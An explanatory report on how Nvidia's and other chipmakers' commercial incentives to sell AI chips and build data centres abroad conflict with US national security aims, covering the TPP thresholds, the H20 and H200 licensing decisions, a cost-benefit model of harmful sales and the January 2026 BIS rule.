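# How commercial incentives in AI chips and data centres conflict with US national security interests

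## AI chips, data centres and the US interests at stake

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. They also build or supply many of the largest data centres that use these chips, and they profit from selling to almost anyone who can pay. The US government regards the chips as a strategic good. Since October 2022 it has stopped some foreign sales, attached conditions to others and, more recently, promoted many. The restrictions mainly target China, but they also affect buyers in Southeast Asia, the Persian Gulf and elsewhere, because those regions host large data centres and some chips pass through them on the way to China.

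A company that sells a chip abroad keeps the revenue, but if the chip then helps a rival state's army or AI developers, the harm falls on the United States at large rather than on the seller. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Export controls are the government's main tool for making sellers take it into account. The companies, and parts of the government, argue that refusing to sell also harms security because it hands customers and revenue to Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

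### From the design to the paying user

Nvidia, a California company, dominates the AI chip market. AMD is its main American competitor, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Nvidia's B200 is a convenient example because the research institute Epoch AI has estimated the cost of each of its parts. The chip belongs to the Blackwell generation, the one before the Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia now ships.

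Nvidia designs the B200 chip but owns no factory that could make it. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the two dies in each B200 cost about $900. The most expensive part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the dies that supply them with data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM, and the 192 gigabytes in a B200 cost about $2,900. TSMC then joins the dies and memory in a single package for about $1,100. Failed packages add roughly $1,000 because the dies and memory inside them cannot be recovered. Power components and testing bring the total to around $6,400. The chip reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

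Most of the difference goes to Nvidia. The implied margin of about 80% is somewhat too high, because Epoch AI leaves out research and software costs, and Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies that probably have lower margins. But Nvidia's accounts also show high profits. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in 93% of the revenue.

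Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with about $20 billion of the increase going to memory makers. These figures measure suppliers' sales, not their profits.

Server makers then build the chips into trays and racks with cooling, power and networking. *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) lists two Taiwanese companies, Foxconn and Wistron, in the supply chain of a later Blackwell model. Assembly is a high-volume business with thin margins. The finished racks go to two broad groups of data-centre owners. The very large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing. The other group,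 made up of specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before.

An owner such as Microsoft, Google or CoreWeave either uses the machines itself or rents out compute, the computing power for training or running AI models. Tenants range from AI developers with contracts for tens of thousands of chips to small firms paying by the hour. The tenants' customers, who pay for chatbots or coding tools, ultimately finance the chain.

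American companies take much of the profit from designing chips and renting out access to them, while most of the physical production happens in East Asia. A chip that Nvidia sells to a foreign customer does not have to enter the United States, which complicates US efforts to control it.

### What "national security" covers

Officials tend to give one reason for restricting or encouraging chip sales. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), wrote that US policy sent "mixed signals" about the country's ultimate goals. This is partly because the term "national security" covers at least four different aims.

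The oldest US interest at stake is limiting what rivals can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance when it explained its chip rules (BIS, 2023). It reasoned that China could train AI models on advanced chips and use the models to design and operate such systems. BIS is also concerned about civilian sales, because Chinese policy encourages the military use of commercial technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster now describes the controls more broadly, as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for any frontier AI, civilian or military.

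A different aim is to keep the largest share of the world's compute under US control, either on American territory or held by companies subject to US law. A data centre that a foreign company owns and runs in a friendly country can reduce the US share even if it does nothing to help China's army.

The United States also has an interest in other countries relying on its technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of America's "full AI technology stack" to countries willing to join an American-led alliance, and an executive order the same month set up an American AI Exports Program, as HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* recounts. The rationale is that chips, software tools, cloud services, models and developers form an AI ecosystem whose parts work best together. Programmers who have written code for Nvidia's software find it hard to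 switch to Huawei's, and a government whose ministries run on American clouds has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

Finally, the government wants to protect the infrastructure from theft, sabotage and loss of supply. A June 2026 executive order, which the White House summarised in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems and to protect critical infrastructure. The order deals with networks in general and barely covers AI data centres. Dependence on Taiwan is the more concrete worry. In his January 2026 proclamation on semiconductors, which the Congressional Research Service (CRS) analyses in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump found that American factories could not meet the country's demand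 and defence needs.

The sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the summer of 2025 shows how these aims conflict. The company made the H20, a slower relative of its H100, for Chinese customers. The administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* collects the arguments that followed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the sales would deprive Huawei of a "giant market share". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips". Both arguments were about keeping China reliant on American chips. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican critic of the sales, argued from capability, warning that the chips could strengthen China's military. The sale slightly reduced the American share of compute, since every H20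 in a Chinese data centre adds only to China's total, and it had little effect on the safety of American infrastructure.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. If Chinese buyers could have obtained equally good chips from Huawei, blocking H20 sales would have cost Nvidia money and achieved little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones catch up, so any reliance the sales created might not last. Even if the facts were settled, officials would still have to decide how much Chinese capability to accept now in return for Chinese dependence later. A large data centre in the Gulf involves a different choice, between reliance and compute share.

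The companies' case for foreign sales also bears on national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, states that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. A chip designer who argues that foreign sales pay for the next generation of research is appealing to an aim that Congress wrote into the law, though a particular sale may or may not serve that aim.

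### How an export control works

Export controls require sellers to get permission for some exports. Whether a seller needs permission, and how likely BIS is to grant it, depends on the item, its destination and who will use it.

BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. It also sorts countries into groups, of which the most relevant here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Its Entity List names organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. For AI chips, BIS also checks where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so that a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rules by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

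If a sale needs an export licence, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects the application unless the seller can overcome that presumption. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers regard this as "effectively barring" the export, though it is not a legal ban and BIS can approve exceptions. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application against set conditions without presuming an outcome. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

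US export controls can apply to chips made in foreign factories in two ways. They cover foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal amount of American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover goods that a foreign factory makes with specified American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied that rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing chips in October 2022. Because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools or design software, few AI chips fall outside the rule. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls because, it said, Huawei had developed them in breach of the rules.

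Suppose Nvidia wants to ship B200s from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Shanghai company. Nvidia needs a US licence even though the chips never enter the United States, and its application faces a presumption of denial because the data centre's owner is headquartered in a D:5 country. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre and rented the machines to the Shanghai company, the chips would not have a Chinese owner. BIS wrote a specific rule for that arrangement only in November 2026.

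### Total processing performance and the rules of 2022 and 2023

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced, and sellers have a strong incentive to design around it. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. It stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose connections it had cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

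In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, usually 8 or 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A seller can usually multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second, which already includes the doubling, by the bit length. That figure has to be the one for "dense" arithmetic, not the one manufacturers like to advertise, which assumes the chip skips zeros.

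The server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16, or 2,368.

BIS set the main threshold at 4,800. On its own that would have invited designers to sell one big chip as several small ones, so the agency added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The 2023 rule put data-centre chips into two bands:

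- The upper band takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Sellers could use a licence exception for these if they notified BIS before shipping to China.

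The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19, which puts it far inside the upper band. The H20 has the same area of silicon but a density of only about 2.9. It was evidently designed to fall just short of the lower band, which it misses by 32 points of TPP on one test and by 0.3 of density on the other.

TPP also measures arithmetic performance but does not account for memory, even though the speed of a model in daily use often depends on how fast memory can deliver data. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but carries more high-bandwidth memory, with 96 gigabytes compared with 80. For running trained models, it is considerably more than a seventh as useful as an H100.

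After the 2023 rule, the consultancy Rhodium Group interpreted the US government's message to chip designers as "don't even bother" developing powerful chips for China, because new rules would eventually restrict them too. Nvidia developed the H20 for China anyway. The government restricted the H20 about a year and a half after the 2023 rule, then reversed the decision within three months.

### Timeline

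The entries up to September 2025 rest mainly on the chronology of the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for sales of the A100, H100 and similar chips to China, and restricts chipmaking equipment.
- January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS adopts TPP and performance density, which catch the A800 and H800, and widens the list of countries.
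- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more entities on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- April 2025: The government requires a licence for the H20, which halts its sale to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The administration reverses its decision on the H20 and launches its programme to promote AI exports.
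- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that give the government 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee.
- January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.
- May 2026: The Commerce Department clears about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, by Becher's account.
- July 2026: The Commerce Department eases controls for the United Arab Emirates.
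- September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- November 2026: BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips to companies from D:5 countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The September 2026 order changed the terminology but not the controls. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand. The Bureau of Industry and Security now uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same processors as before. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still say AI.

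## Why companies want to sell and build abroad

High profit margins give a chip company a strong reason to look for more buyers in almost any country. For the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. The goods cost $24.1 billion, which left a gross margin of 75%. Nvidia spent another $7.1 billion on research and development and $1.4 billion on sales and administration. The remaining $63.7 billion, or 66% of revenue, was operating profit.

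### Where the revenue comes from

Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. The annual figures below are from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of a note to Nvidia's accounts, and the last column is from the July 2026 report. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar year 2025.

| Customer's headquarters ($ billion) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
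| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Other | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 96.2 |

American customers accounted for 62% of revenue in the July quarter. Customers headquartered in China accounted for 8%, down from 20% in fiscal 2024.

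These figures are a poor guide to where the chips run. Many direct customers are manufacturers or distributors that pass the chips on. Most of Taiwan's share probably comes from server makers that build racks for data-centre owners elsewhere. If an American cloud company buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale can count as American.

Nvidia's older method, which assigned revenue by the customer's billing address, was even less informative. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion for Singapore in fiscal 2025 and $17.1 billion for China, figures that match the billing method. By customer headquarters, China's total for the same year is $25.0 billion, and Singapore is included in an "Other" category that totals only $4.4 billion. Large American and Chinese companies were probably being invoiced in Singapore, so the billing figure is poor evidence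 of how many chips stayed there or went on to China.

The $7.9 billion for China in the July quarter is harder to explain, and Nvidia does not break the figure down. The company describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. Its shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia can still sell many gaming and workstation processors in China, but these are unlikely to account for the other $7 billion or so, because its worldwide revenue from everything outside data centres was only $7.2 billion. Some of the $7.9 billion was probably networking equipment, or data-centre goods that Chinese-headquartered companies ordered for use in other countries.

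### What Nvidia has told investors about China

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the Chinese AI chip market was worth about $50 billion and was effectively closed to American companies. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it was reporting was $44.1 billion. Huang's estimate covered what Chinese buyers might spend with all suppliers, and he had an interest in stressing the loss. By the October quarter of 2026, Nvidia took in more than $50 billion every six weeks. The Chinese market is still valuable, but Nvidia depends on it much less than it did.

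Nvidia has already lost money on chips it could not deliver. When the US government began to require a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, the company was left with inventory and purchase obligations for a chip that had few other buyers. It took a $4.5 billion charge, which cut that quarter's gross margin by about ten percentage points, to 60.8%, compared with 75.0% a year later.

US export licences did not restore Nvidia's chip sales to China. BIS began to license H20 exports in August 2025, but the Chinese government restricted purchases and Nvidia could not sell its inventory. That November, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). H200 sales were similarly weak in 2026, when Nvidia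 took a further charge of $0.4 billion and shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Nvidia assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its $130 billion forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, as secwatch.observer notes.

Nvidia tells investors that it cannot currently make a competitive data-centre product for China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. It argues that its absence from China helps rivals attract customers and developers who will later support those rivals in other countries. These warnings appear among the risk factors in its filing, where companies have a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. Nvidia also says that the Chinese government held back the sales BIS had licensed.

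### Why one more sale matters

A new generation of chips costs billions of dollars to design, however many are sold, but each additional chip is cheap to make. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate and the lowest reported price, each extra B200 Nvidia sells contributes about $23,600 towards research, other overheads and profit. Chip companies therefore want to sell each design to as many customers as they can.

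Companies have less incentive to sell chips abroad when factories cannot keep up with demand, and Nvidia currently reports supply constraints. If an American customer would have bought the same B200, Nvidia gains from a foreign sale only if the foreign buyer pays more. The incentive is stronger for older or slower chips that American customers no longer want, provided that making them does not use up scarce parts.

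Investors also expect growth. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that revenue would rise 70% in the next fiscal year. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $3.8 trillion in mid-November, with the shares down about 17% for the year even though quarterly revenue had doubled. That value is less than 15 times annualised profit for the October quarter, which is not high for a company growing this fast. Investors seem to doubt that today's profits will last, and new foreign markets are one way for management to reassure them.

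Nvidia's contracts with suppliers give it a more concrete need to keep selling. Its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity totalled $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. By October the total was $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The goods Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some orders, but it would still have to pay for others if demand fell.

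Nvidia depends on a small number of customers. The very large cloud companies, most of them American, accounted for 69% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 55% in the July 2026 quarter, according to figures in Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 44% of total revenue, although some of them may have been manufacturers buying for others. Big customers can bargain over prices or replace Nvidia's chips with their own, as Google and Amazon already do in part. Selling to buyers in other countries makes Nvidia less dependent on these customers.

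Governments are particularly attractive buyers. The industry uses "sovereign AI" to mean compute and models that a state wants to keep under its own control. A government that wants a national data centre will not accept renting machines in Virginia instead, so the chip company has to export to serve it. Nvidia names sovereign customers as one source of growth in its data-centre sales outside the very large cloud companies. Those sales rose 138% in a year, to $40.3 billion in the July quarter, but the accounts do not include a separate figure for governments.

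### How Nvidia finances its customers

Many newer AI companies want more chips than they can pay for, and lenders are wary of them. Nvidia has begun to use its own finances to close this funding gap. Under an arrangement it introduced in mid-2026, a specialist cloud company buys Nvidia equipment and Nvidia promises to rent the computing capacity, typically for six years. The cloud company can rent the machines to someone else at a higher price, which reduces Nvidia's obligation and may give Nvidia a share of the rent. Nvidia sells its equipment at the start but has to pay for the capacity later if too few other customers rent it. It had made $36 billion of these promises by July 2026.

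The largest guarantee supports a project in the United States. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments if OpenAI, the tenant of a planned campus in Ohio, defaults. In return, the campus will house only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments in July and had promised to invest another $25 billion, partly in companies that develop AI models. Gains on its shareholdings made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of the fiscal year. Its combined commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by the October quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

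The Straits Times reports that critics call this kind of financing circular because some of the money Nvidia puts into its customers returns as revenue. It also gives Nvidia an interest in having the machines rented out after it has sold them. If Nvidia has promised to pay for unused capacity in a foreign data centre, it benefits when any tenant takes that capacity, including a Chinese one where the law allows it. Nvidia does not list the countries where its cloud partners operate, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

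### Power, land and capital abroad

Companies that build data centres need land, electricity and a great deal of capital, and in the United States they often have to wait for some of these. Nvidia warns investors that power shortages, slow permits and local opposition could delay its customers' projects. Cheaper electricity may make a foreign site attractive, but getting a power connection sooner can be worth far more.

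A government with spare power and a large investment fund, as in parts of the Persian Gulf, can offer a data centre builder cheaper electricity, cheaper loans and an earlier opening date. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion to build and equip, runs at full load and earns $10 billion a year in rent. It uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so a price two cents lower per kilowatt-hour saves about $175 million. If the owner borrows the whole $40 billion, an interest rate one percentage point lower saves $400 million a year. Opening six months earlier brings forward $5 billion of revenue, which matters a lot because newer chips quickly reduce the value of old ones.

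Building abroad also has drawbacks, including political risk, distance from users and the need for export licences. The Ohio campus shows that companies will also invest enormous sums at home when they can secure power and financing there.

### When the company gains and the country loses

A simple model shows when a profitable sale is bad for the country. Let *m* be the company's margin on the sale and *e* the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost. If the company cares only about money, it sells when:

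m > e

The country has other things to count. Let *s* be the spillovers, meaning benefits to other Americans such as knowledge from research that the sale helps to fund. Let *c* be the security cost, the harm to US security that the seller does not pay for. The country gains when:

m + s > c

The expected penalty does not appear in the second condition because a fine only moves money from the company to the government. Putting the two conditions together, the company sells and the country loses when:

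e < m < c − s

The table applies the model to a sale of 1,000 chips for $30 million. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Sale | Margin | Spillovers | Security cost | Expected penalty | Company's choice | Net result for the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal, low security cost | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0 | Sells | +12 |
| Legal, high security cost | 20 | 2 | 50 | 0 | Sells | −28 |
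| Illegal, weak enforcement | 20 | 2 | 50 | 6 | Sells | −28 |
| Illegal, strong enforcement | 20 | 2 | 50 | 30 | Refuses | 0 |
| Illegal, low security cost, strong enforcement | 20 | 2 | 10 | 30 | Refuses | 0, but gives up a gain of 12 |

With a security cost of $50 million and spillovers of $2 million, the country loses from any sale with a margin below $48 million. Under weak enforcement, the company therefore makes harmful sales whenever its margin is between $6 million and $48 million. Strong enforcement narrows that range to $30–48 million. An expected penalty of exactly $48 million would eliminate harmful sales, because the company would sell only when the country also gained. In principle, a fee on legal sales could have the same effect, but it would have to equal the security cost minus the spillovers. A fixed percentage of the price, such as the government's 25% charge on H200 sales,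 would equal that amount only by chance.

The model overstates the US gain from the sale because it counts the whole margin, although foreign shareholders own part of any large listed company. And if chips are scarce, *m* should include only the extra profit compared with selling to the next buyer, which may be small.

The hardest number to find is *c*. Nvidia knows its margin precisely, while officials have to estimate what a buyer will do with the chips and how much that will matter to US security. In the example, a legal sale benefits the country as long as each chip does less than $22,000 of harm. That harm may also depend on how many chips a rival has in total, which a salesperson looking at one order has little reason to consider. The first thousand chips might make little difference, while another thousand might complete a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

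### What happens if a competitor takes the sale

A company that turns down a harmful sale may achieve very little. If Nvidia refuses an order and AMD fills it with an equivalent chip, the harm to US security is the same, and Nvidia's $20 million margin goes to AMD. Each company therefore has reason to sell, even if both would accept a rule barring both from selling. This is a good argument for export controls, which bind all American sellers.

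Competition from Huawei raises a different problem because US rules cannot stop Chinese companies from buying Chinese chips. If a US ban blocks the $30 million order from the example and Huawei replaces 80% of the lost computing power, the ban prevents only 20% of the $50 million security cost, or $10 million, while the country gives up $22 million in margin and spillovers. If Huawei can replace only 40%, the ban prevents $30 million of harm and is worth having. The ban breaks even when Huawei replaces 56%. This calculation leaves out any benefit to Huawei from the extra revenue, which would strengthen the case for selling.

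Companies often argue that if they do not sell chips abroad, someone else will. If the other seller is American, this is a reason for a restriction that covers every seller. The argument counts against the restriction only if the other seller is beyond the reach of US law and can supply comparable chips in quantity.

### Chips designed just below the limit

A performance threshold abruptly changes the seller's incentives, because a chip just below it needs no licence while one just above it may face a presumption of denial. The security risk barely changes at that point, since a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,399 is practically as useful as one with 2,400. A company that can sell only chips below the threshold will usually earn most by making the best chip that stays under it.

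In its chips for China, Nvidia cut the features that BIS measured and kept others that customers valued. The A800 and H800 had slower connections between chips but kept most of their arithmetic speed. After BIS changed its test, Nvidia made the H20, which had less arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This closed the gap in the rules that had allowed H20 exports, but Nvidia had already built up a large stock of the chips.

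Designing for a threshold is therefore risky, because a chip made for one restricted market can lose most of its value when the rules change, as the $4.5 billion charge showed. The weaker chips also caused Nvidia legal trouble in China, where the competition regulator reached a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. The regulator said this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

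Nvidia kept these designs within the limit BIS had published, so it would be unfair to treat them as smuggling. If chips below the limit still did serious harm, BIS had set the limit too high or measured the wrong things. Companies also need some certainty about the rules, because they begin designing chips years before they sell them. BIS could make the cutoff less abrupt by tightening conditions gradually as performance rises, but its officials would then have to make more case-by-case decisions, and companies would have more to argue about.

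### Research funding and the risk of a security failure

The companies' best reply is that foreign sales help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of fiscal 2027, up 62% from a year earlier. Much of the increase went on staff and on computing power for its own researchers. A larger market gives a company more reason to invest in an expensive design, because it can spread the cost over more sales.

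Nvidia is not currently short of money for research, though. In the same six months, it spent about $46 billion on share repurchases and dividends, more than three times what it spent on research. Research spending also fell from 9.2% of revenue in the July quarter of 2025 to 7.4% a year later, because sales grew faster. If Nvidia lost some Chinese revenue, it would probably cut payments to shareholders before it had to abandon a chip. The argument is stronger for a smaller designer with thinner margins, or for Nvidia in a long downturn.

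The model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On average, Nvidia spends about $2.2 million on research for every $30 million of sales, which is roughly the spillover in the example. Research often benefits people outside the company that pays for it. If its value to other Americans were three times its cost, or $6.6 million, the sale would benefit the country as long as the security cost stayed below $26.6 million, instead of $22 million. That would change the result in close cases, but a sale that did $50 million of harm would still leave the country worse off.

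Companies also face risks if their chips end up helping an adversary. Nvidia warns that it could be penalised for breaking export rules even if it did so unknowingly. A scandal could also lead the government to restrict many legitimate sales. If a $20 million sale carried a 1% risk of new rules that would cost the company $5 billion in profit, the expected loss of $50 million would exceed the value of the sale, and the company would do better to refuse it.

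This gives a large company with a long future a reason to check its customers carefully. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls in November 2026, as Washington was tightening its rules on shipments to Southeast Asia and on foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms. The Straits Times describes it as the board's first major governance step since Huang resigned the week before. The incentive is weaker when the harm would take years to appear or nobody could trace it to a particular seller. It is weakest for a small reseller with one large order to fill and little other business to protect.

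## Licensed chip sales to Chinese companies

Nine months after the US government stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, it began allowing licensed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of almost 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips. Far fewer had arrived by November, when Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

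### From the H20 to the H200

When the government let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had made the chip part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. The government was now bargaining with a control that officials had justified on security grounds. BIS licensed sales from August in return for 15% of the proceeds, but sales stayed small because Beijing limited purchases.

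Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The government would take 25%. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

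This was a much larger concession than the one in July, because the H200 is the same chip American companies had been using to train their own models. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. The administration defended the concession by arguing that Nvidia had moved on to better chips, which China still could not buy.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for every H200 they send to China and qualify for case-by-case review only if they meet a list of conditions.

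The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The figures in the table come from the chipmakers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
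| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the limits with existing products in mind, since the MI325X falls within half a per cent of the TPP limit. Their weakness is that they apply to each chip separately. Exporters must report how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, but the rule sets no maximum speed. About 2.3 H200s can do as much arithmetic as one B200, so a buyer with enough money, space and electricity can make up much of the difference by installing more H200s.

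BIS also meant to limit the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. That condition is in the rule's summary, but the regulatory text has no separate test for it. Applicants only have to report how many units they have shipped to American commercial customers and explain any changes to the chip's specifications. On a literal reading, a chip launched later could qualify once it had some American buyers.

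The volume limit does more to stop companies designing chips for China. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of that of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not be exported there under this limit.

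The count of US shipments starts when the product first went on sale, so American purchases from before the rule existed raise the H200's allowance. Each product has its own allowance, and the rule does not cap the total compute that China may receive. BIS would have to keep a running total of its approvals, because export figures omit chips that it has licensed but exporters have not yet shipped. The US shipment count is also hard to check, because Nvidia's sales figures do not reliably show where its chips run.

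Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Normal lead times can lengthen when demand is high, which makes a delay hard to prove. The certification covers chip factories but does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which can be just as scarce.

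An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The lab chooses the sample and checks the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds. This should catch an exporter who sends more powerful chips than the licence allows, unless the sample includes none of those chips. Testing does not prevent misuse of chips that match their description.

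The testing requirement also affects the route the chips take. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. BIS still presumes that it will deny shipments to China from other countries and transfers between companies inside China (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian et al., *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The same presumption applies to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries.

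The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips. Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will access them remotely. They must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures the building, although the rule sets no minimum standard for physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

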